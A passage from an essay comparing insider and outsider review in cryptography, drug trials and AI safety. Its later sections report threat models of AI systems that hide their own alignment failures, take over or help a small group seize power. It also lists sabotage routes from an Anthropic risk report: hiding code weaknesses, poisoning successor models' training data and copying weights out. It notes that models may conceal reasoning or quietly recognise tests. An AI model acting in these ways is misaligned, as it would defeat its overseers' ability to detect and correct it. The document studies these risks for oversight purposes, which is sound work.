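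The reviewers seem to have been right about the cipher. The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, and nobody has published a practical way to break it. Their interim report noted that the security of calls depended on the whole system and that they had extended their review to other components, but the findings they published in July covered only the algorithm.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part that gave the police access. Each call carried a block of data identifying the chip and its stored key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that the police could not unlock. Blaze could discover this by experimenting on a working device, without seeing Skipjack.

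The invited experts had security clearances and access to the secret design, but Blaze was free to choose what to test. Outside evaluators at AI companies may also have to work within a scope that the company sets.

### Public attacks on 69 designs

In 2017 NIST published 69 complete submissions to a competition for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signature schemes that should resist quantum computers. Anyone could attack them. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) reports that attackers had found problems with eight by the end of that year, within weeks of publication.

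In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 until November 2023. He took the smallest parameter set each team had proposed for real use, and counted a design as broken if a published attack on it was easier than searching for a 128-bit AES key. He counted doubtful cases as unbroken.

| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
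| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those, not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein lists demonstrated attacks for 20 of the 33 broken designs, and some of those attacks took less than a second. The other 13 count as broken because of estimates of the work an attack would need, and one of those estimates was only just below the limit. Counting only demonstrated attacks would lower the overall share of broken designs to 29%.

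The designs NIST chose did worse than those it passed over. Bernstein calculates that random selection would have produced a result this bad less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs that were also weaker, or that its choices may have attracted more attackers. The calculation treats each failure as independent, although four of the ten failed designs belonged to one mathematical family and were broken together.

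The encryption scheme SIKE was based on a method from 2011, so cryptographers had studied it for about a decade when NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its post-quantum standardization process in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem from pure mathematics that cryptographers working on SIKE had not connected with it. Researchers in an open field can share blind spots too, and it took people with a different background to find this one.

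### Breaks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have kept finding weaknesses since Bernstein stopped counting. Fluri and colleagues gave AI models 191 tasks drawn mostly from four NIST competitions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 found an attack on KINDI, a design Bernstein had counted as unbroken, and exposed an error in KINDI's published security proof. If the attack meets his criteria, his count of broken designs rises to 34 of 69.

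The benchmark also provides a rough check on the 48%. Its creators knew of practical attacks on 47 (26%) of its 183 candidates from the four competitions, almost all of which were losing entries. This is close to the 29% of Bernstein's designs with demonstrated attacks, so the post-quantum competition may not have been unusually bad.

NIST opened a separate call for signature schemes in 2022. In December 2025, participants on its mailing list discussed a new attack on two candidates, UOV and MAYO (Heiser, 2025). NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* shows that both still advanced after 18 months of evaluation, as did a scheme called HAWK.

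In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but they did not know whether anyone could find it until Claude did. For the smallest version of HAWK, which was made deliberately weak as a challenge, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

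The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, The Hacker News (2026) reports. A second paper, Dao's *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (2026), refuted another HAWK security claim, which its designers had based on a published academic analysis.

The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and one of its designers told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme was weaker than hoped but not completely broken. The researcher Van Gent had been working towards such an attack and believes he was one modest step away.

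The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks too few people have ever studied public-key problems closely enough to rule out further attacks. Publishing a design lets outsiders check it but does not guarantee that enough of them will.

### How often capable designers leave a serious flaw

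Many of the 69 designs had received little outside checking when they were submitted. The 48% is therefore a rough estimate of how often capable designers leave a serious flaw that others can find within six years. With only 69 designs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 59%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some related designs were broken together.

A few submissions came from less experienced teams, which raises the figure, and others used methods that outsiders had studied for decades, which lowers it. The 28 submissions NIST chose are a fairer sample of expert work, since they had survived a year of public attack and a review by NIST's cryptographers. Of these, 36% still failed.

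Outsiders found 21 of the 33 known failures in the first round, which lasted about a year. The other 12 took longer to find, and SIKE was broken more than four years after its submission. If users had needed an answer within a year, as they might in a crunch, even very active public scrutiny would have missed more than a third of these failures.

These shares cannot be used to calculate b, the proportion of errors in a shared blind spot, because they count flawed designs rather than errors, and nobody recorded how many mistakes each team corrected before submitting. The count also does not show whether a team missed a flaw because its members shared an assumption or because they needed one more able colleague to spot it.

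The 48% also doesn't measure the failure rate of secret ciphers, which could be much lower. The competition attracted new and unusually ambitious mathematics, and it rewarded speed and small keys. A secret agency might use older, better-understood methods, employ more reviewers and know unpublished attacks, as the designers of DES did.

It could also be higher. Competitors knew that strangers would attack their work within days and publish the results under their own names, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. The designers of A5/2 and TEA1 expected no such attack, and neither do a company's staff or its AI agents when they write up an alignment result that only colleagues will read.

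## Drug trials and blood tests known in full only to their makers

Unlike the designers of a secret cipher, a drug company knows that outside experts will study its work. To sell a new medicine in the United States, it runs trials and has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which examines the data in confidence. FDA staff see far more of the research than doctors and academics, who read what reaches the journals. Outsiders can later obtain many of the FDA's reviews and compare them with what the journals published.

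### What the regulator sees

A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application. Before the trial starts, the company submits a protocol that fixes how it will collect and analyse the data, including the primary outcome, which is the measure that decides whether the trial succeeded. After the trial, it reports the result using those methods and gives the FDA the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

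These rules block two easy ways to make a drug look better than it is. The first is to leave out failed trials. By the usual statistical standard, a trial of a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of favouring it by luck, so a company that ran 40 such trials could expect one success. A doctor who saw only that trial would think the drug worked, but the FDA would see all 40. The second is to switch to a different outcome after seeing the results. If a trial of the same useless drug recorded 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would favour the drug would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Fixing the primary outcome in advance brings the chance back to 2.5%.

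### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of antidepressant trials with what journals had published. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his team collected the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then searched the medical literature for each trial and, if they found nothing, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

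| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 (94%) reported as positive. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Eleven trials were published as successes against the FDA's judgement, although none had shown a significant benefit on its primary outcome. Nine of those articles left that result out, and the other two put a more favourable result ahead of it.

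The unpublished trials distorted the published record more than the misleading articles did. If the 22 unpublished failures had been published as failures, and nothing else had changed, 66% of the published trials would have looked positive.

Turner and his colleagues also calculated effect sizes, meaning the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo (a dummy pill), divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For all the drugs together, the effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, an inflation of 32%. For single drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. So omitting trials raised the apparent effect by about 0.06, and favourable reporting of the published ones added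 another 0.04.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all of its trials, so doctors were prescribing drugs that worked, but less well than the literature suggested. The team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the 23 trials they counted as unpublished had probably appeared in print.

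Referees could not have corrected this. They would have needed the protocol to notice that the primary outcome had changed in one of the 11 misleading articles, and they never see a trial that nobody submits. Replication helps only a little more. Bayer and Amgen exposed weak findings by repeating published experiments, but repeating a published trial does not reveal that four unpublished ones failed.

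### Newer drugs, smaller gap

Fourteen years later, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published openly as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37 by the 2022 paper's count, though the 2008 paper counted 3 of 36). The inflation of the effect size halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

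Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, five of them trials of vilazodone. The other two, of desvenlafaxine, found no significant benefit. The authors combined them in one article and used a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, which made the pooled result significant. They reported the pooled result in the abstract but didn't give the separate results until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner's team pooled the two trials by the original method, the effect size was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance.

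Several rules had changed between the two groups of drugs. The American government opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

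These changes probably account for much of the improvement, but Turner and colleagues concede that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to the same improvement without them. Four drugs are also too few to separate a general trend from the habits of a few companies.

### The fight over Tamiflu

Tamiflu is the Swiss company Roche's brand of oseltamivir, an influenza drug that the FDA approved in 1999. From 2004 governments stockpiled it against a pandemic, hoping it would keep people out of hospital. The United States had bought nearly $1.5 billion worth before swine flu arrived in 2009. Most of the evidence that the drug prevented hospital admissions came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials and reported that it cut admissions by 59% and chest infections needing antibiotics by 55%. Roche had sponsored all ten trials, paid for the analysis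 and employed some of the article's authors. Only two of the trials had appeared in full in journals.

The FDA had the full reports and did not believe the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications. Jefferson and Doshi (2014) report in *Multisystem failure* that its medical officer called the drug's benefits "modest" six times in a four-page document. Tamiflu's label stated that it had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial infections, and in 2000 the agency told Roche that its advertising on this point was false or misleading. The European Medicines Agency, which had only partial reports, accepted the claim, as did the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency.

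Independent academics accepted it too. Cochrane, an international network of researchers who combine the evidence on medical treatments, concluded in 2006 that Tamiflu reduced complications, mainly because its reviewers had included the 2003 article. Without the underlying reports, they could check the article no better than any other reader could. In 2009 a reader of the review pointed out that eight of the article's ten trials were unpublished. The reviewers asked for the data behind the article, and its authors replied that they did not have it and referred them to Roche.

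Roche did not hand over the full reports until 2013. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) describe its earlier responses in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*. In October 2009, Roche said it was concerned that the reviewers' request might conflict with a similar analysis by another group. It then offered a confidentiality agreement that would have barred them from disclosing the data or even the agreement's existence, and they refused to sign. That December it promised full reports "within the coming days" but released about 3,200 pages in which no report was complete. In August 2010 it questioned the reviewers' independence, and in April 2011 it told them they already had all the detail they needed.

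This is the reviewers' account of the dispute, though they quote Roche's letters and give the dates. Some of Roche's requests were fair. It asked to see the reviewers' analysis plan before it released more. Regulators require such plans from drug companies, and the reviewers sent one. Roche also cited patients' privacy, although it could have removed personal details from the reports.

In response to a request in 2011, the European regulator released more than 20,000 pages, but 15 of the 16 reports were incomplete, apparently because the agency had never asked Roche for the rest. Roche released 77 full reports in 2013, after the BMJ began a campaign and published the correspondence.

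The resulting Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), drew on more than 160,000 pages about 46 trials of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. The findings on Tamiflu appeared separately as *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014). In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by 16.8 hours but made no detectable difference to hospital admissions. Patients on Tamiflu reported pneumonia less often, but the trials did not confirm the diagnoses with laboratory tests, and the benefit was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The drug caused nausea in about one adult in 28 and vomiting in about one in 22.

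The review left the claim about hospital admissions unsupported but did not disprove it. Few people in the trials went to hospital, so the result was compatible with anything from a 43% reduction to a 50% increase. The Science Media Centre, which checks health stories for journalists, stressed that the review did not call the drugs ineffective. Critics also objected that the review counted everyone who had enrolled, including patients who turned out not to have influenza. According to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a later analysis funded by Roche found a benefit only in patients with a confirmed infection. That benefit was about a day's faster relief of symptoms, so the two sides disagreed little on this point. The average over everyone treated is arguably more useful to a doctor who has to prescribe before any test result comes back.

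The review did not immediately change policy. When it came out, the CDC still recommended the drugs on the basis of observational studies, and the World Health Organization still listed Tamiflu as an essential medicine.

### Theranos

The FDA had at least seen Roche's data. Theranos, a private American company, said it could run many laboratory tests on a few drops of blood, but it had published almost nothing that scientists could examine. In *Stealth research*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Ioannidis (2015) pointed out that The Wall Street Journal, Fortune and Forbes had featured the company but the peer-reviewed literature had not. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found two articles with Theranos employees among the authors, both on unrelated subjects.

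John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how research goes wrong, warned that stealth research, which companies develop and promote without publishing, leaves everyone unsure which evidence to trust. He did not claim that Theranos's tests were inaccurate, and he had no data to judge them. He also acknowledged that journals can be hostile to innovation, which gives an honest company some reason to avoid them. The Stanford Daily reports that Theranos's lawyers tried to persuade him to recant or soften his criticism and that he declined. Later that year Eleftherios Diamandis, who headed clinical biochemistry at a Toronto hospital, disputed the company's claims about speed, cost and pain, also without access to its results.

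Staff inside the laboratory could see more. *Startup Ethics* recounts the testimony of Erika Cheung, who joined in October 2013 as a new graduate, at the trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes. Cheung testified that before running a patient's vitamin D test, she checked the company's Edison machine with a sample whose vitamin D level was already known. The machine failed twice, with readings more than two standard deviations from the true value. A colleague from the research department then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out a result. Cheung said that this happened often and that nobody had defined what counted as an outlier.

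If a sound machine's errors follow a bell curve, it will fail such a check about 4.6% of the time and fail two in a row about 0.2% of the time, so two failures in a row were a strong sign of a fault. Once staff may delete whichever readings cause a failure, the check can no longer detect anything, however often they run it.

Theranos sold its tests to the public, so outsiders could have checked them without the company's cooperation. They could have sent blood from the same person to Theranos and to an established laboratory and compared the results. To examine an unreleased AI model, outsiders would need the developer's cooperation.

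A later Stanford analysis gives a rough idea of how common stealth research is. Of 47 health companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion, 22 had no highly cited medical papers, according to Healthcare Dive. Citations are a crude measure, since a sound paper may attract few, and the analysis did not test whether the companies' products worked.

### Honest error and selective reporting

Bothe believed his figure for carbon, and Newport's engineers believed their depth recorder. A better-placed colleague could correct these honest errors by pointing them out. Selective reporting is more like the weakened TEA1 radio cipher, because the people who choose what to publish already have the unfavourable results.

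The antidepressant trials are a case of selective reporting, in which the distortion came from choosing which trials and outcomes to publish. Turner's team did not find that the trials were badly run or the data false. Some of the people involved may have sincerely thought that a failed trial was uninformative.

The Tamiflu case combines ordinary weak trial design with withheld evidence. Half of the trials had not listed complications as an outcome in their protocols, and none had defined pneumonia. Roche later admitted of its data on complications that "we weren't that stringent at the time." But the 2003 article presented those data without any such warning, and Roche then withheld the reports that would have revealed the weakness. At Theranos, on Cheung's account, staff chose which measurements to keep, which goes well beyond leaving a bad result unpublished.

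### What the regulator could and could not fix

Companies or journals had obscured 33 of the 36 unfavourable antidepressant trials by the time doctors read about them, but the FDA knew about all 36. A confidential reviewer can therefore correct selective reporting very well if it knows in advance which studies are planned and can reanalyse the data. These figures do not measure the FDA's own mistakes, because Turner's team treated the FDA's judgements as correct.

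Confidential review also depends on what the reviewer asks for. The European agency approved Tamiflu without the full reports, and two of the outside experts it consulted had appeared in Roche's promotional material. A regulator may reach the right conclusion without persuading anyone else. The FDA stated its doubts on Tamiflu's label but never publicly challenged the CDC or the health department for making stronger claims, and governments spent billions on the drug based on those claims.

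Outsiders can learn from a trial register that a study exists, but not much about what happened in it. Researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, checked whether documents from 16 of its assessments gave complete information on 12 items about methods and outcomes. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that the full study reports were complete on 90% of items, register entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%. Enforcement has also been weak. By January 2022 American authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for late or missing results uncollected, and many journals still accepted trials registered late or not at all.

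Released documents let outsiders find what regulators missed or kept to themselves. After a lawsuit in 2004, the British company GSK agreed to post details of its trials online. Later analyses relied on these disclosures to link its diabetes drug Avandia to heart problems, and Europe suspended the drug in 2010. But the Tamiflu reviewers needed more than three years to get the reports, and by the time they published, the trials were about 15 years old.

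AI developers also choose which of their evaluations to describe. They could register each one with an outside body before running it, along with the measure that will decide the result. Registration would take minutes and would reveal any evaluation that was never reported. It suits a final safety test better than exploratory research, in which people revise the question as they learn. A full reanalysis of the raw data would take far longer, perhaps too long when alignment work is moving fast.

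## Alignment research kept private on purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest alignment research groups. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its alignment research private, partly because it feared that good results might help other people build dangerous AI. Unlike Roche, which withheld reports that might have hurt sales of its drug, MIRI had no product to protect. In 2020 it reported publicly how its main private project had gone.

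### The 2018 policy

Developers train nearly all current AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a model's internal numbers so that its answers improve. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so it is hard to inspect. In 2017 MIRI began looking for a different way to build AI systems that would make their reasoning transparent from the start.

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced in the institute's *2018 Update* (2018) that its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

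Soares worried mainly that a better understanding of how to control an AI system might also help people build a more powerful one. He compared two kinds of result, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, which always show how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer but never faster, so publishing it carries no risk. Probability theory cannot recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not predict which kind of result MIRI would find, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

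He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas they had not yet judged safe to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the policy, they could have an idea first and consider its dangers later, before releasing it. Finally, explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and few AI researchers had found a use for MIRI's earlier theories anyway.

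Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit staff, raise money and get feedback from researchers elsewhere, but he still expected it to speed up the research overall. He treated lost feedback as something that would make the work harder, but did not discuss whether outsiders might show that the whole approach was mistaken.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

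### How the secrecy worked

MIRI had become secretive before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, recalled that researchers were not supposed to ask each other about their work, because the question might force someone on a secret project to reveal that it existed. Instead they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. The German Army had a similar rule that only people who needed a report should see it, which apparently kept Bothe from learning of Hanle's correction.

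Taylor also said she was discouraged from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion would make it come sooner. Such a rule stops people from testing the belief that time is short, which is one of the main reasons for the secrecy.

Her account relies on her own memory of events several years earlier, and much of it concerns other matters that former colleagues dispute. In a LessWrong comment under the post *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, Soares called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted."

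### Why the project failed

By December 2019 MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach.

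Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. He did not mention secrecy, though it could have contributed to bad execution or a flawed theory, since an outsider might have noticed either one sooner.

The ideas might well have failed even if MIRI had published them. MIRI was trying to replace the method behind almost all modern AI, and the research agenda it published in 2014 had not solved alignment either. Publishing might also have attracted few useful critics. The Montreal professor David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Soares complained in 2018 that readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

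Insider review did work in one respect. Unlike the Bureau of Ordnance, MIRI's leaders gave up on their own favourite project after about three years and said so publicly. They said this was partly because researchers lived and worked together during the pandemic, which gave them faster feedback and made them more willing to change direction. MIRI also continued to receive funding despite its secrecy. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

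But nobody outside MIRI can check whether it was right to give up. Soares himself still had some hope in the underlying theory. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some research areas or why it failed. So other researchers cannot learn from its mistakes and may repeat them.

A later MIRI project gives more direct evidence about secrecy. Thomas Kwa worked from September 2022 to September 2023 on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Kwa describes the team as an "info bubble", meaning that ideas Soares shared could not leave it without his approval. The project's purpose was to learn Soares's way of thinking,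 so it was hard to tell which ideas came from him, and this strongly discouraged the team from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought those ideas were too close to ones that could make AI more capable.

Kwa eventually discussed the project with another alignment researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had known about them. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to be likely. This episode is the clearest sign that secrecy wasted time at MIRI, though Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, poor communication with Soares and a lack of concrete problems to work on. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the team could have worked openly until its results became impressive and then gone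 private. Soares's 2018 argument implies that this might be too late, because an idea that looks harmless can turn out to be dangerous years after somebody publishes it.

Independent researchers could help separate the effects of bad ideas from those of secrecy by reading MIRI's private notes from 2017 to 2020 in date order and recording when they would have stopped the work. They would also need to read notes from successful projects, without knowing which projects had succeeded, because it is easy to spot flaws in work that you know has failed.

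### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

MIRI was a small institute working on theory. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, worries about a company keeping a finished system secret. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that someone will train it before the end of the decade.

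His first premise is that the company would keep it secret for some months. He guessed that companies already announced a major new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected leaders to wait longer once AI could automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. He thought automation would also make the secret easier to keep, since fewer people would need to know. Events in 2026 only partly fit this premise, since Anthropic told the public about its unreleased Model 2.

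Secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to work out whether the AI was aligned. Company leaders and a few government officials would then decide which of that group's warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the White House to consult few outside experts, because each one might leak the secret.

He also thinks the decision-makers would be biased, because they would have approved the training methods themselves and would want to believe they had not taken huge risks. He imagines them rejecting a redesign that would let staff read the AI's thoughts as too expensive and probably unnecessary. He offers little direct evidence for this prediction. The torpedo engineers at Newport did trust their own instruments over other people's net tests, but they are a single famous case.

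A small, biased group could still correct its mistakes if they became obvious. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends heavily on his next premise, that some alignment failures make an AI system try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He expects at least a few such failures if development is hurried and largely automated. Even one could be catastrophic once an AI is more capable than its overseers and has broad access to the company's systems. He concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned AI that its developers believe is aligned.

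If the alignment work succeeded, the same few people would have unprecedented power. They could use the AI to take over the government. They might also misuse it in smaller ways, such as asking it how to avoid a trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on LessWrong doubted that openness would help prevent a concentration of power. The commenter argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals will have the power, whether or not the public is watching, and that if the developers tell the president, the power may pass to him. Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, accepts that a tiny group would still make the decisions. He argues only that openness would let more people influence them and make an outright seizure of power less likely.

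He would keep the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, away from terrorists, but give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in use inside the company. The company would also publish a safety case, a written argument that its systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without approval. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

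### The case for closure

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was dangerous because it would intensify the race to build AGI, which someone who neglected safety might win. Some of his readers still worry about this. One argued that publishing test results, giving outsiders access and letting employees talk would show rivals which research directions work and help them raise money. Rivals could also train their own models on the leading model's answers. The same reader suggested that the companies with the best security may also spend the most on safety. If so, a rule forcing everyone to disclose would hurt the most careful companies most and help the most reckless.

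Outside access could also help attackers. AI companies have been reluctant to give even academics versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests. Another reader replied that companies could monitor ten thousand researchers closely enough to limit misuse, and the first reader largely agreed.

Insiders also know the models better. Outsiders may raise objections that staff dealt with months ago, and somebody still has to answer them. The people best able to answer have the least time to spare in a crunch. If the crunch lasts three months, a week spent on public debate uses about 8% of it. That lost time matters, though answering a critic takes much less time than training another model with a flawed method.

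Closed groups can also share results privately. MIRI kept the option of giving findings to other closed safety groups. Conjecture, another alignment organisation, published its rules for handling dangerous information partly so that groups with similar rules could talk more freely, though it conceded that secrecy can hurt productivity. Private sharing is fast and avoids most leaks, but a closed group will naturally share with people it already trusts, who are more likely to have the same blind spots.

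IBM's closed work on DES succeeded, but the team knew which attack it had to resist. Alignment researchers have no comparable list of the ways a powerful AI might fail.

### Who would learn the secret anyway

Kokotajlo's main reply is that secrecy might hide an AGI project from the academics and legislators who could criticise it, but not from foreign rivals. He expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking, even if it cannot obtain the weights. Similarly, the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

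The history of the bomb only partly supports this, because American physicists did keep Fermi's measurement of carbon from the Germans. The reply also applies less well to domestic competitors. One of Kokotajlo's readers doubted that American companies spy on one another as effectively as the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project, so they might learn a lot from disclosure. Another thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, but that the public can dismiss rumours as hype until a credible source confirms them.

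Publishing training methods or weights would directly help a rival build a stronger model, but publishing a safety case mostly would not, as Kokotajlo points out. Neither would reporting that a company's test for deception does not work. Outsiders could check much of the alignment work without learning how to train the model.

MIRI's project was harder to divide in this way because it was looking for a safer way to build AI from the ground up, and anyone could have used such a method. Some safety secrets need protection for a different reason. A detailed description of a monitoring system might help an attacker evade it, and a future model might learn the same tricks if the description ended up in its training data. Kerckhoffs's principle may not carry over from ciphers to AI monitoring, because nobody has shown that monitoring still works when the attacker knows its design. Companies could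 let a few outsiders examine such details confidentially and publish the rest.

### What evidence would settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Companies know when they first had each capability and when they announced it, so they could roughly measure how much disclosure speeds up competitors by comparing how quickly rivals caught up before and after the announcement, though rivals may have been close behind anyway.

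If outsiders audited a random sample of a company's finished alignment projects and found almost no serious mistakes that insiders had missed, the case for keeping this work private would be much stronger. Failures that conceal themselves are harder to count. To study them, researchers could train a model to hide a flaw and see whether insiders and outsiders can find it, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

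MIRI's claim that people think more freely in private is even harder to test. It relies on what researchers said about their own thinking, and they may have felt freer without having better ideas.

Evidence cannot settle how much power a small group should have over everyone else, or how much extra risk from rivals is worth accepting to limit that power. Kokotajlo calls secret training unethical as well as unsafe. Even if insiders caught every error, they would still have taken an enormous risk on behalf of people who did not know about it.

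## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' own risk reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports that resemble the safety cases Daniel Kokotajlo wants. It has shown more of the evidence than the public sees to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests what AI models can do and whether they might escape human control.

In the first report, *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage on their own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as the models hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models or copying themselves out of the company's computers. It made three claims relevant to all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely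 to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

A reviewer has to check the evidence for each claim and whether the claims together support the conclusion. METR calls a fault significant if it casts real doubt on a claim but the main conclusion still holds, and critical if it would probably overturn that conclusion. In three reviews published by May 2026, METR recorded no critical issues.

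### The first two reviews

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received a draft of the risk report on 20 August 2025, including the passages Anthropic planned to cut from the public version. Anthropic also supplied a draft review by its own Stress-Testing Team, samples of test data and answers to a checklist of assumptions METR wanted to rely on. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check for misstatements. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

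In one checklist question, METR asked whether training had put any pressure on the model's chain of thought, meaning its written reasoning. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes there, it may learn to leave out evidence of misbehavior and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

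METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing about it. The model might also recognise that it was being tested and not say so, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR considered serious harm from this unlikely, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

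METR also recommended that Anthropic explain more fully how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power behind Opus 4, but it did not publish the estimate. METR thought this reasonable, although it could not verify the figure.

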